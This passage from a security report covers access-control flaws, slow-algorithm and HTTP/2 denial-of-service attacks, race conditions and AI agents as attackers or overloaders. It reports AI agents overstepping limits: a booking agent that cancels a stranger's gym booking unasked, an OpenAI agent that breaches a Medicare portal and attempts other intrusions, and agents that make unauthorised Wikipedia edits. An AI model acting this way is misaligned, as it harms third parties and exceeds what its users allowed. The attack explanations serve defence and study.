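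OWASP published a much higher figure in 2021, but that figure, 94%, is the share of applications tested for some form of broken access control, not the share that had it. Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* misreports it as the share of tested applications with the flaw. InstaTunnel's *Broken Access Control* (2025) keeps OWASP's wording but attaches the figure to the 2025 edition.

The 100% figure is harder to dismiss because Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* attributes it to OWASP, right after quoting the 3.73%. Most likely, it is also a coverage figure, meaning that contributors tested every application for at least one of the 40 types, and someone made the same mistake when reporting it. The data OWASP describes couldn't show that every application had a flaw.

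Tests find any particular type of broken access control in a small minority of applications, but there are about 40 types. It would therefore be wrong to conclude either that a typical web application almost certainly has broken access control or that it has a 96% chance of being free of it. The true rates are probably higher than the tests show, because automated tests tend to overlook errors such as a missing ownership check. The tested applications also aren't a random sample, and companies that pay for security tests may differ from those that don't.

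### The gym's waitlist

On August 10, 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class in Melbourne. The agent's owner, named as Andrew Bird in OODA Loop's *AI Agent Hacks Gym to Get Its User a Spot*, had asked it to book classes. It ran on OpenClaw and, according to the software developer Willison (2026), used Claude Opus 4.6.

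The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent first found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that it had already cancelled the first person's booking as a test, and that Bird was now third. Bird told it to undo the change. It couldn't, because the server blocked one user from adding another to a waitlist and returned status code 403.

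The software thus checked ownership when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, but not when someone cancelled. This is the same mistake as with the invoices, except that the user could delete another customer's record instead of reading it. The programmers must have known about ownership checks, since they had written two. The early bookings suggest that a second check was missing, perhaps because only the gym's own booking page enforced the limit.

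This diagnosis comes from the agent's messages to Bird. The company that makes the booking software told the ABC it doesn't discuss specific security matters. But the diagnosis fits what happened, since one kind of request succeeded and the other two failed.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) described the episode as an example of the risk that an agent will reach its goal by a shortcut its user didn't want. It advised developers of online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to use appropriate authentication. This advice is sound in general but would have done little to protect this gym. Bird's agent was using a customer's legitimate account, so authentication had worked, and an ordinary scanner would probably not have flagged a successful cancellation. ASD also suggested using AI to check software,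 which looks more promising because an AI agent found the gap in an evening without anyone asking it to look.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The second case became public on September 24, 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September 10.

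Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on June 19, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

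*OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report, confirmed by OpenAI, that the company's AI attempted four breaches in May and June during ordinary data-gathering tasks. The other targets included a university's digital library in New Mexico and a public repository of US employment data. Only the Medicare attempt appears to have succeeded.

The first reports did not make clear which check had failed. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that the portal existed to give statistics to the public and accepted requests without a login. Novaknown was sceptical of Albanese's statement that the agent had also written files to an internal server, because OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names.

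In an email that later became public, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its model had sent commands through the page where the public requests reports, and that the server had obeyed them although the model never logged in. The model read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also wrote to the server, as Albanese had said, by creating a small test file, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency's security staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

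The portal therefore had no login by design. Its flaw was that it didn't limit what an anonymous request could make the server do. This makes the case more like the unchecked input behind injection than the gym's missing ownership check, although many news reports grouped the two cases together.

Neither OpenAI nor the government has disclosed the exact defect, so it is hard to classify further. It may have been an unpublished flaw of a familiar kind, or a published flaw in an old component that nobody had patched. Novaknown notes that the portal still used the web address of a department that changed its name in 2020, which suggests it was getting little attention. A government review might settle the question, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers have released only its 18 recommendations. Albanese called the direct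 consequences of the incident minor.

### Whether "hacked" is the right word

Caruana, who compared the AI to someone climbing through an unlocked window, adds that human attackers have exploited existing weaknesses this way for decades. Novaknown objected more narrowly that the word blurs the difference between using a public service as designed and getting into parts it was never meant to expose.

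The Next Web reports a different point about the gym case from the security researcher Florian Roth, who said the agent was arguably following its user, because Bird had asked to move to first place when no legitimate feature could do that. The ABC's account counts against this, since it puts the first cancellation before Bird's question.

Caruana's argument would rule out most hacking, which normally means finding an existing weakness and using it without permission. A burglar who climbs through an unlocked window is still a burglar. The word "hacking" fits the Medicare case easily, because the model made a government server carry out instructions that the server's owners never intended to allow. It is also accurate in the gym case, but it suggests more skill than the agent needed, since the agent sent a normal cancellation request for somebody else's booking.

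Caruana has a point about the owners' responsibility, at least for the gym's software supplier, but Caruana's remedies fit the case less well. The column recommends multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), encryption and up-to-date software. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government gave its agencies similar advice in 2026, telling them to fix long-neglected fundamentals. These measures help against stolen passwords and published flaws. But Bird's agent was using a valid account, and no available update would have added the missing ownership check, because the gym's supplier had never written one.

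## Slow algorithms and data structures

The gym's booking software carried out a request that it should have refused. A program can also fail on a request it should accept, if it takes minutes or hours to compute the answer while other users wait. Anyone who knows which input takes that long can send it to make the service unavailable, which is a denial-of-service attack. One such request may be enough, so the attacker may not need to flood the service with connections.

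Programmers usually choose an algorithm for its speed on typical input, but many popular algorithms are far slower on a few unusual inputs. Ordinary users almost never enter these inputs by chance, but an attacker can send them on purpose. Security researchers call this an algorithmic complexity attack.

### When every key lands in the same slot

The standard example is the hash table, which lets a program find a stored item without searching all the others. When a coach submits the form on the coaches' site, the request contains named fields, such as "team" and "players". The web framework typically stores each value in a hash table under the field's name, which is its key. It calculates a number, called a hash, from the key and uses it to choose one of many slots. To find the value again, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot.

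Two keys sometimes get the same slot, so each slot holds a list. Before adding a key, the program compares it with every key in that slot's list to check for duplicates. With enough slots, the lists stay very short, so an insertion takes roughly the same time however full the table is.

Now suppose every key gets the same slot. The first insertion needs no comparisons, the second needs one, the third needs two, and the last of n keys needs n − 1. The total is

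0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

For 100,000 keys, that is about 5 billion comparisons, which take 50 seconds on a computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second. Doubling the number of keys roughly quadruples the work, so 200,000 keys would take more than three minutes. Normally, 100,000 keys would take about 100,000 steps, or one millisecond.

If hashes are spread evenly over b slots in a hash table, the chance that n keys all share a slot is (1/b)^(n−1), or one in 10^27 for ten keys and 1,000 slots. But many hash functions were designed for speed and always give the same result for the same key, so someone who knows the function can work out in advance which keys will collide.

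### From Perl in 2003 to most web languages in 2011

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) described these attacks as a new class and tried them on real software. They prepared two sets of about 90,000 short strings for the programming language Perl. One set collided in version 5.6.1 and the other in version 5.8.0, which used a different hash function. Each version needed nearly two hours to process the set that collided in it, but under two seconds for the other set.

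Other programs were affected less, or in different ways. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to load some 143,000 addresses, a delay its users might never have noticed. Bro, which watches a network for intruders, slowed from about 1,200 packets a second to 24. Attack traffic slow enough to send over a dial-up modem made Bro miss up to 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect, so a second attack could have passed undetected in the meantime.

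Crosby and Wallach also pointed out that these attacks work on programs written in safe languages, whose automatic length checks stop buffer overflows but don't prevent a correct program from running slowly.

They recommended universal hashing, a remedy that dated from 1979 and was in common textbooks. Few programmers used it, and eight years later most of the web had the same problem. In December 2011, oCERT, a group that coordinated security reports for open-source software, published an advisory based on work by Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde (oCERT, 2011). It covered Java, PHP, Python, older versions of Ruby and the V8 JavaScript engine, along with several web servers. Web applications stored the fields of a submitted form in a hash table, often without limiting their number. An attacker could therefore send specially made requests that kept a processor fully busy, for up to several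 hours on some systems.

The advisory called the flaw "practically identical" to the one from 2003. The repairs were still uneven. Python's new versions included randomised hashing but left it off by default.

### Patterns that backtrack

Programs often check text against a regular expression, a compact description of what the text should look like. One for dates might require two digits, a slash and two more digits. The code that does the comparison is called the engine.

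Many regular expression engines work by backtracking. When a pattern allows more than one reading of the text, the engine tries one, and if the rest doesn't fit, it returns to its last choice and tries another. This is usually quick, but some patterns allow two readings of every character, so the number of combinations doubles with each character. Thirty characters give 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. If none fits, the engine may have to try them all before it can reject the text. At 100 million combinations a second, that takes about 11 seconds, and with ten more characters it takes about three hours.

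*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) examined a search feature in software that a language model had written. In a local timing test, the search pattern took 6.5 milliseconds on 20 characters, 208 on 25 and 6,655 on 30. Every five added characters multiplied the time by about 32, or 2^5, so the time roughly doubled with each character.

This kind of flaw is known as ReDoS, short for regular expression denial of service. With many slow patterns, the time grows as the square or cube of the text's length rather than doubling with each added character. That slower growth was still enough to take down a large part of the web.

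### Cloudflare, July 2, 2019

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile requests. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account of how one of its filters stopped the network for 27 minutes.

At 13:42 UTC an engineer released a new rule for detecting cross-site scripting, and Cloudflare's systems distributed it worldwide within seconds. The rule contained a pattern that backtracked heavily. Processor use across the network rose to nearly 100%, visitors to customers' sites got error pages, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Engineers first wondered whether this was a new type of attack, but ruled that out by 14:00. At 14:07 they switched off the whole filter, and two minutes later traffic was back to normal.

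Ordinary visitors' requests caused the problem at Cloudflare, without any attack, because the filter had to apply the rule to so many of them. A simplified version of the pattern took 23 steps on a text of three characters and 555 on one of 22. This growth is far slower than doubling with each added character, which would have required about 12 million steps for the longer text.

The bad pattern is only the first of eleven causes on Graham-Cumming's list. A few weeks earlier, someone had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use during a rewrite meant to save processor time. The tests checked whether the rule caught the right requests, but not how long it took. The rule was running in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the engine still had to do the matching. Staff had trouble reaching their control panel because it relied on the network that was down.

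Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its filter rules by hand. It also decided to replace the backtracking engine.

### What the remedies cost

With keyed hashing, a program chooses a random secret when it starts and uses it in every hash, so an outsider can't predict which keys will share a slot. The slowdown is small. When Crosby and Wallach put universal hashing, which uses such a secret, into Perl, two scripts that did little except use hash tables ran within about 10% of their previous speed. A more awkward problem is that the table may list its contents in a different order on each run, which breaks programs that depend on the order. The hash function itself must also be good. oCERT (2012) reported that the MurmurHash family, used in versions of Ruby and Java among others, also had predictable collisions.

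Another remedy is to limit the damage from collisions. When a slot becomes crowded, the program replaces its list with a balanced tree, a structure in which each comparison rules out about half of the remaining keys. A search among 100,000 keys then takes about 17 comparisons, so the bad case needs at most about 1.7 million in total, which takes 17 milliseconds instead of 50 seconds. The tree requires extra memory, more complicated code, and keys that can be sorted. Java's standard hash table has worked this way since Java 8.

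The thorough solution for text patterns is a linear-time engine, which Ken Thompson described in 1968. It reads each character only once, and after each one it records every place in the pattern that it could have reached. Different ways of reaching the same place count as one, so for a given pattern the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. These engines lack some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, so a team that switches may have to rewrite some of its patterns.

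Repairing the patterns automatically is less dependable. In *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026) tested a repair tool on several collections of patterns. The tool produced 62 corrections for the collection drawn from programs with published ReDoS flaws, but 30 of the corrected patterns still looked vulnerable. It also tends to impose arbitrary length limits, so a corrected pattern may reject text that the original accepted.

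Size caps are the easiest defence to add. If the coaches' site accepts at most 1,000 fields in a form, the worst case is 499,500 comparisons, which take five milliseconds. The Apache web server already limited requests to 100 header fields in 2003. A cap will occasionally reject a legitimate large request, and it only works if it is low enough. Crosby and Wallach mention a size-limited table in Linux, yet 400 packets a second could still overload a four-processor server. Caps are also a poor defence against a pattern whose matching time keeps doubling as the input grows, because many ordinary names and email addresses are longer than 30 characters. A time limit on each match works better there, although it may reject a valid entry when the server is busy.

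A length limit also has to apply to every input an attacker can send. The library ua-parser-js, which developers download about 46.5 million times a week, identifies a visitor's browser and device from request headers. It limited the length of one header but not of another that went through similar matching.

### AI models looking for slow code

In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's coding agent Codex could find that gap. They gave it the library's source code and switched off web search. The flaw became public only after the release of the model Codex was running. The agent found the slow pattern, noticed that the length limit didn't apply to the second header, confirmed the slowdown by running a test and reported the flaw. A human reviewer could have done the same, but would have had to think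 of comparing the two headers. Only one of the 40 flaws in the test set was of this type, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would find such flaws.

In *ShadowProbe*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scans a program for functions likely to be slow, such as those that copy a long text inside a loop. A language model then writes a small test program that feeds each function larger and larger inputs. The tool runs the test program and measures how fast the running time grows.

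Xie and colleagues evaluated the tool on Python's email module, where their own review had identified 69 slow functions among 281 candidates. It found 71% of them, with about 27 false alarms. Without the timing runs, when it had to judge from the code alone, it found only 7%. A conventional tool that searches for slow inputs by trial and error also found 7%, even after considerable manual preparation. The language model therefore contributed mainly by writing good tests, and the timing measurements identified the slow functions. The model didn't need to be especially strong, since the older GPT-4.1 found 74%, though with more false alarms.

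The tool was then run on five large projects: the standard versions of Python and Java, the compilers for Zig and Rust, and vLLM, a program for running language models. It found 162 slow functions that nobody had reported, including one that dated from 2013. The maintainers had confirmed 84 and fixed 41 by the time of publication.

These are unpublished flaws of a familiar kind in some of the most carefully maintained software there is, so it is hard to argue that only careless programmers leave them behind. But the tool counts a function as flawed if its running time grows too fast, whether or not an attacker can supply the input. Outside the email module, many of the Python cases were in the code that reads command-line options and in a text editor for beginners, where users would mostly be slowing down their own computers. The email cases are more worrying because mail software processes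 messages from anyone.

### Slow code that AI models write

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025) studied code from real ChatGPT conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers extracted 1,203 regular expressions, ran four detection tools on them, and classed 354 (29.4%) as vulnerable based on the results. None of the conversations included a warning from the model that a pattern might be slow.

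Khanmohammadi and colleagues think 29.4% is probably an overcount. A slow pattern does no harm if it never runs on untrusted text, if the engine doesn't backtrack, or if the program sets a time limit. Detection tools also give inconsistent results. When Mahassadi and colleagues compared five of them, 1,411 patterns were flagged by at least one tool, but 74% of those were flagged by only one, and just five patterns were flagged by all five.

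It is also unclear whether people do any better. Mahassadi and colleagues classed about 15% of the patterns in RegexLib, a public collection that programmers copy from, as vulnerable, and they cite an earlier study that put the share in published Python modules at 1%. The three figures come from different tools and different rules for combining them, so they can't show that ChatGPT was twice as bad as RegexLib or 29 times as bad as Python programmers. The conversations also involved versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

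The search feature with the 6.7-second delay is more recent, but it is a single case. It was also an injection flaw, because the program built its pattern directly from the visitor's input.

Better evidence is scarce partly because slowness is hard to test for. An injection test succeeds if it retrieves the secret data, but an overload test needs a threshold. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates security tests for AI-written code, left resource exhaustion out of its main results because such tests often raised false alarms. It was unclear how much memory use should count as excessive.

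### Whether attackers use these flaws

Mahassadi and colleagues collected 490 published ReDoS flaws. The number published each year peaked at 103 in 2020 and has since been around 60, a tiny share of all CVE entries. None of the 490 is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

Their other source, a list of 5,000 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation, suggests the opposite. The list combines CISA's catalogue with data from three industry partners, and it includes 277 of the 286 ReDoS flaws published between 2019 and 2023. Mahassadi and colleagues conclude that, if the result holds up, ReDoS may be the type of flaw that attackers are most likely to exploit.

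The 97% rate is probably too high, because it would mean that attackers had exploited nearly every ReDoS flaw, however obscure the software. The partners' data may record something weaker than a successful attack, such as a scan or a detection rule. None of the 490 entries refers to a Metasploit module, and a widely used forecast of exploitation gives ReDoS flaws no higher scores than others. But CISA's catalogue also has gaps, because a company whose server stalls for ten minutes may restart it and never learn why.

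None of these studies and advisories describes an AI-assisted attacker exploiting a slow algorithm in a real target. Tian and colleagues cite two 2026 reports of attackers who used coding agents, but don't connect either to this type of flaw. In one, the attacker got in through cross-site scripting. An AI-assisted attacker may still have exploited a slow algorithm without anyone publishing it, or without the victim recognising it.

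A stalled server gives a thief nothing to sell, and this is a more likely reason than cost for attackers to hold back. *ShadowProbe* spent about $0.006 per function on its language model, so testing all of the roughly 15,000 functions in standard Python would cost around $90. Attackers who only want to disrupt a site, or to extort its owner, can rent a flood of traffic without studying the site's code.

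## Missing limits on simultaneous work

A slow algorithm lets a single request keep a processor busy for minutes. A server can also stop answering because too many requests are in progress at once, even if none of them needs much computing. Every unfinished request takes up memory, and on many servers it also occupies a worker, which is a process or thread that handles one request at a time.

### Little's law

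The number of requests in progress depends on how fast they arrive and how long each one stays. In a stable system, where over time as many requests finish as arrive, the averages obey Little's law:

work in progress = arrival rate × time each item takes

Textbooks write Little's law as L = λW. John Little published a proof in 1961 and reviewed the law's uses in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). As Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains, it holds for any pattern of arrivals, any number of servers, and any order in which they take the work.

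Suppose the coaches' site has 200 workers. If each request takes 0.1 seconds, the site can serve 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 requests a second. If each takes 30 seconds, it can serve 200 ÷ 30, or fewer than seven a second. The site has lost 99.7% of its capacity, although nobody is sending more requests than before.

During those 30 seconds, the workers may just be waiting for an overloaded database, or for a visitor with a poor phone signal to finish sending a form. An administrator who watches only processor use would think the server was idle.

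If 100 requests a second keep arriving, the system is no longer stable. The queue grows by about 93 requests every second, and after a minute some 5,600 are waiting. Many of the visitors who sent them will have given up and pressed reload, and each reload adds another request.

### What each limit caps

Programmers have several standard ways to keep work in progress under control, and each caps something different.

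| Defence | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | How long one request may take | The number of requests |
| Concurrency limit | How many requests are in progress at once, for one client or in total | How many quick requests a client sends one after another |
| Rate limit | How many requests one client may start in a given period | How long each request lasts |
| Quota | One client's total use over a longer period, such as a month | A burst on the first day |
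| Load shedding | How much new work a busy server accepts | Which visitors it turns away |

A rate limit alone does not protect against slow requests, because it restricts how often requests arrive but not how long each one takes. Suppose the coaches' site allows each client ten requests a second. A client that sends seven a second stays within the limit, but if each request lasts 30 seconds, that client will soon occupy all 200 workers. A five-second timeout would reduce this to 35 workers. A concurrency limit of ten per client would reduce it to ten, however long the requests last.

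Someone who controls 20 computers could still use up the site's capacity without exceeding the limit on each one, so the server also needs a cap on the total and a way to refuse the excess quickly. These defences can also block legitimate visitors. A short timeout cuts off visitors with a poor phone signal, and a limit per network address can lock out a school whose pupils all share one address.

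### Requests that stop counting

A concurrency limit also fails if the server counts the wrong thing. HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, lets a browser run many requests over one connection, each in its own "stream". The server can cap the number of open streams, and either side can cancel a stream, for example when a visitor leaves a page before the pictures have loaded.

In August 2023 attackers began opening streams and cancelling them immediately, a technique known as Rapid Reset. A cancelled stream no longer counted towards the limit on open streams, but the server had already started work on the request, and there was no effective limit on how fast a client could start new streams. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports a peak of 398 million requests a second, compared with 46 million in the largest attack of the year before. NGINX,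 a widely used web server, added a limit on new streams that applies even when the client cancels them at once, according to *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* (Shread, 2023).

Two years later researchers at Tel Aviv University found a variant, MadeYouReset, in which the server cancels the stream. The HTTP/2 standard requires a server to close a stream when the client makes certain errors, so a client can provoke the cancellation. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University explains in *HTTP/2 implementations are vulnerable to "MadeYouReset" DoS attack through HTTP/2 control frames* that the mistake is the same. Many servers treat a cancelled stream as finished while they are still computing the response. The center advises software makers to limit how many cancellations their servers send.

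MadeYouReset did much less damage. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues write in *MadeYouReset* (2025) that the attack affected relatively few implementations, because most major ones had already added limits in response to Rapid Reset or to the standard's own advice. They work for Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, but they also disclose that a library in one of its own open-source products had been potentially vulnerable. A server that counted the requests it was actually working on should have withstood both attacks.

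### Responses that nobody collects

In April 2026 the security team at Okta, a company that makes login software, reported another gap. A client can tell an HTTP/2 server that it isn't ready to receive data, which is useful for slow devices. Some servers prepare the whole response anyway and hold it in memory until the client is ready, though it may never be. Okta's *HTTP2Crash* (2026) notes that exploiting this takes very little bandwidth and breaks no protocol rules, and that the standard doesn't require a memory cap or a timeout for such responses.

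CERT/CC's *Denial-of-service vulnerability in HTTP/2 servers via stalled flow-control conditions* (2026) collects software makers' replies, which show how much a program's exposure depends on small design decisions. Fastly was unaffected because it had replaced a default buffer of unlimited size with a small one. BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, allows 100 simultaneous queries per connection by default and closes inactive connections after 30 seconds, which kept the worst case its makers measured to about 1.6 megabytes per connection. Apache Traffic Server had a cap on streams, but it was "advisory only" and a client could open streams faster than the cap took effect, so its makers fixed the problem by enforcing the cap.

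On some Citrix appliances, the new timeout is off by default even after the update, so a customer who installs the patch is still vulnerable until an administrator sets the timeout by hand. GitHub also questioned the flaw's importance, telling CERT/CC that it couldn't reproduce the reported impact and thought that at most a few kinds of use were affected.

### A flaw found by an AI agent

None of these accounts credits AI with the discovery. The security company Calif published HTTP/2 Bomb in June 2026. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* credits the researcher Quang Luong with the discovery, but it also credits OpenAI's Codex with connecting two weaknesses that people had known about for a decade.

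Two limits were missing or incomplete. HTTP/2 compresses the headers sent with each request, so a small request can expand in the server's memory. Server makers already capped the total size of the expanded headers, but each header also uses some memory of its own, however short it is. Some servers did not cap the number of headers or left certain headers out of the count. The servers also let a stalled request keep its memory for too long. In Calif's tests, a single home computer could make a vulnerable server unreachable within seconds.

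The flaw affected five major products in their default HTTP/2 settings, namely NGINX, Apache's web server, Microsoft's IIS, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora. Calif counted more than 880,000 websites that ran one of them with HTTP/2, though many are behind delivery networks that are much harder to overload. NGINX released a version with a limit of 1,000 headers the day after it responded to the report, and Apache's developers changed their counting the day they heard about the flaw. Microsoft and Envoy had no patch when Calif published, but The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that both issued one afterwards.

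Calif's researchers had AI work from the public patches for the first two products and found that the last three were also vulnerable. They warn that any capable model can turn such a patch into a working exploit. If so, a patch for one product now reveals the same flaw in competitors' products, and their makers may have very little time to fix it.

HTTP/2 Bomb was an unpublished flaw of a familiar kind. Like the slow functions that *ShadowProbe* found, it counts against the strong claim. As far as Calif can tell, no human had combined its two halves to attack these servers. The post's author had reviewed the header compression scheme at Google in 2012 and missed the problem.

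It is less clear who was at fault. Calif argues that when five independent teams read the same security advice and make the same error, the defect is in the standard. The working group responsible for the HTTP standards rejected that kind of argument in its reply to Okta's report, saying that responsibility lies with the engineers who write the servers. But it added that the bug seemed common enough to mention in any revised advice. Under the existing standard, implementers should track how clients use its features and set limits, but they have to work out which limits to set. The record since 2023 suggests that this is difficult.

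The next version of the protocol, HTTP/3, has the same weakness. Féry (2026), in *Header Accordions*, tested ten implementations for the security company FoxIO and found that seven had header limits that were "missing, incomplete, or applied too late". According to The Hacker News' *New QPACK Flaws Can Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (2026), some affected programs checked the size of the compressed headers but not of the expanded ones, while others checked only after expansion, when the memory was already in use. Several unaffected programs, including IIS and Envoy, track the size of the headers as they expand them. Three of the seven had no patch when FoxIO published in October, but there were no public reports of attacks.

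### Floods of traffic

A server can enforce all these limits correctly and still go offline if traffic fills its internet connection, because the limits apply only to requests that reach the server. Attackers generate this much traffic with botnets, which are large groups of infected devices under one person's control.

The largest publicly disclosed flood peaked at 31.4 terabits a second, according to CyberInsider's summary of Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. That would fill 31,400 one-gigabit-a-second connections. A botnet made up mostly of infected Android TV devices caused much of the wider surge at the time. Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026 mentions no larger flood.

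Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit a second in that quarter, down from 805 in the second. The company suggests that police action against four botnets may explain the drop. The timing is a little odd, because Cloudflare dates that action to early 2026 and the number of such attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter.

About 98% of the network floods that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter stayed below one gigabit a second, but 100 megabits a second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, according to the company's report on the first half of the year.

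The remedy is spare network capacity and equipment that filters traffic before it reaches the server. Kiner and April write that organisations would need significant infrastructure to withstand even moderate attacks "with or without patches". Google and Cloudflare both sell that infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. Better-built software would help mainly by making televisions and cameras harder to recruit into a botnet.

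### Two withdrawals from one account

Simultaneous work can also make a program give wrong answers, even when the server has spare capacity. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $100 arrive almost together. The program reads the balance, checks that it is large enough, pays out the money and stores the new balance.

| Time | Request A | Request B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
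| 0 ms | Reads a balance of $100 | | $100 |
| 1 ms | | Reads a balance of $100 | $100 |
| 2 ms | Check passes | | $100 |
| 3 ms | | Check passes | $100 |
| 4 ms | Pays $100 and stores $0 | | $0 |
| 5 ms | | Pays $100 and stores $0 | $0 |

The bank has paid out $200, but the account looks normal because it shows a balance of zero rather than an overdraft. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step happens first. Each request followed the rules, but request B acted on a balance that was out of date by the time it paid.

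One fix is for request A to lock the account before reading the balance, so that request B has to wait. When A has stored the new balance and released the lock, B reads $0 and the server refuses the withdrawal. The lock has to cover both the reading and the writing. Every server that handles withdrawals also has to use the same lock, so a lock in one server's memory won't work if there are several servers.

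The other repair is an atomic update, which the database carries out as one indivisible step. The program sends a command to subtract $100 if the balance is at least $100, and the database reports whether it did so. Only one of the two requests can succeed, and the program pays out only after a success.

Only one request at a time can hold a lock, so the others have to wait. If each withdrawal holds the account's lock for 10 milliseconds, then by Little's law the account can handle at most 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 withdrawals a second. That limit hardly matters for one person's account, but it would matter for a single counter that every visitor to a busy site updates.

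Race conditions are easy to miss in testing. A programmer who tries one withdrawal at a time will get the right answer, and a customer who clicks twice, half a second apart, will miss a gap of a few milliseconds. But a program can send both requests together and retry until the timing works.

### Clients that don't get tired

Many services have relied on human impatience for protection, though nobody planned it. If a coach forgets a password, the coaches' site might send a six-digit code and ask the coach to enter it. A person without the code will give up after a few guesses, but a program making ten guesses a second can try all million codes in about 28 hours. If the site cancels the code after five wrong guesses, the chance of guessing it is one in 200,000.

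Simple scripts could do this long before language models. An AI agent can be just as persistent at tasks where each attempt calls for some reading and judgement, such as going through every form on a site, studying each refusal and choosing what to try next. The gym's booking agent was exploring in this way when it cancelled a stranger's place as a test. A rate limit would have slowed the agent but wouldn't have protected the stranger, because one request was enough to cancel the booking.

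The people sending the requests have also changed. Someone who runs a password-guessing script knows its purpose, but someone who asks an agent to research a subject may not know that it is sending thousands of queries to a small organisation's server. Limits therefore also have to protect a site from users who mean no harm.

Agent traffic is growing, though published figures can mislead. The milestone reported in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) covers all automated traffic, including search engine crawlers, not just AI agents. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reported a narrower figure, counting 41.5% more AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

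### Outages linked to agents

The clearest case so far where AI agents may have overloaded someone else's service involves the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. On October 5, 2026, it announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had sent its sites heavy automated traffic. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports millions of requests, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. That service had a partial outage in May, when half of the queries from outside timed out and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old.

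Wikimedia says only that the traffic "may have contributed", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Other users were also querying the service, and even infrequent database queries can use a lot of computing resources, so the number of requests doesn't show how much of the load came from the agents.

There is no good evidence that anyone intended the outage. Novaknown describes the agents as making ordinary queries at a volume no person could reach. An agent collecting facts also gains nothing from making its source time out. But Bot Mutiny reports that the agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia also found unauthorised and potentially malicious edits. The overload was most plausibly a side effect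 of gathering data, though this is not certain.

Limits are an awkward remedy for an organisation that exists to give information away. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) says that Wikipedia copes easily with short peaks, such as during major news events, but that constant, massive bot traffic is a structural problem. Wikimedia runs a paid interface for large commercial users, which moves some of the load and cost elsewhere if those users choose it.

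GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has struggled with rapid growth in traffic rather than with any particular client. GitHub (2026) reported nine incidents of degraded service in May and said that AI-assisted and agentic programming was driving much of that growth. The company began preparing in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold and had raised the target to thirtyfold by February, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

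On August 17, 2026, GitHub was down or impaired for 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* says that traffic reached a new peak and a critical component in one data centre failed to scale with it. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. The post doesn't mention an attack or attribute the outage itself to agents, so the link to AI is indirect, through the growth in traffic that GitHub had described in its May report.

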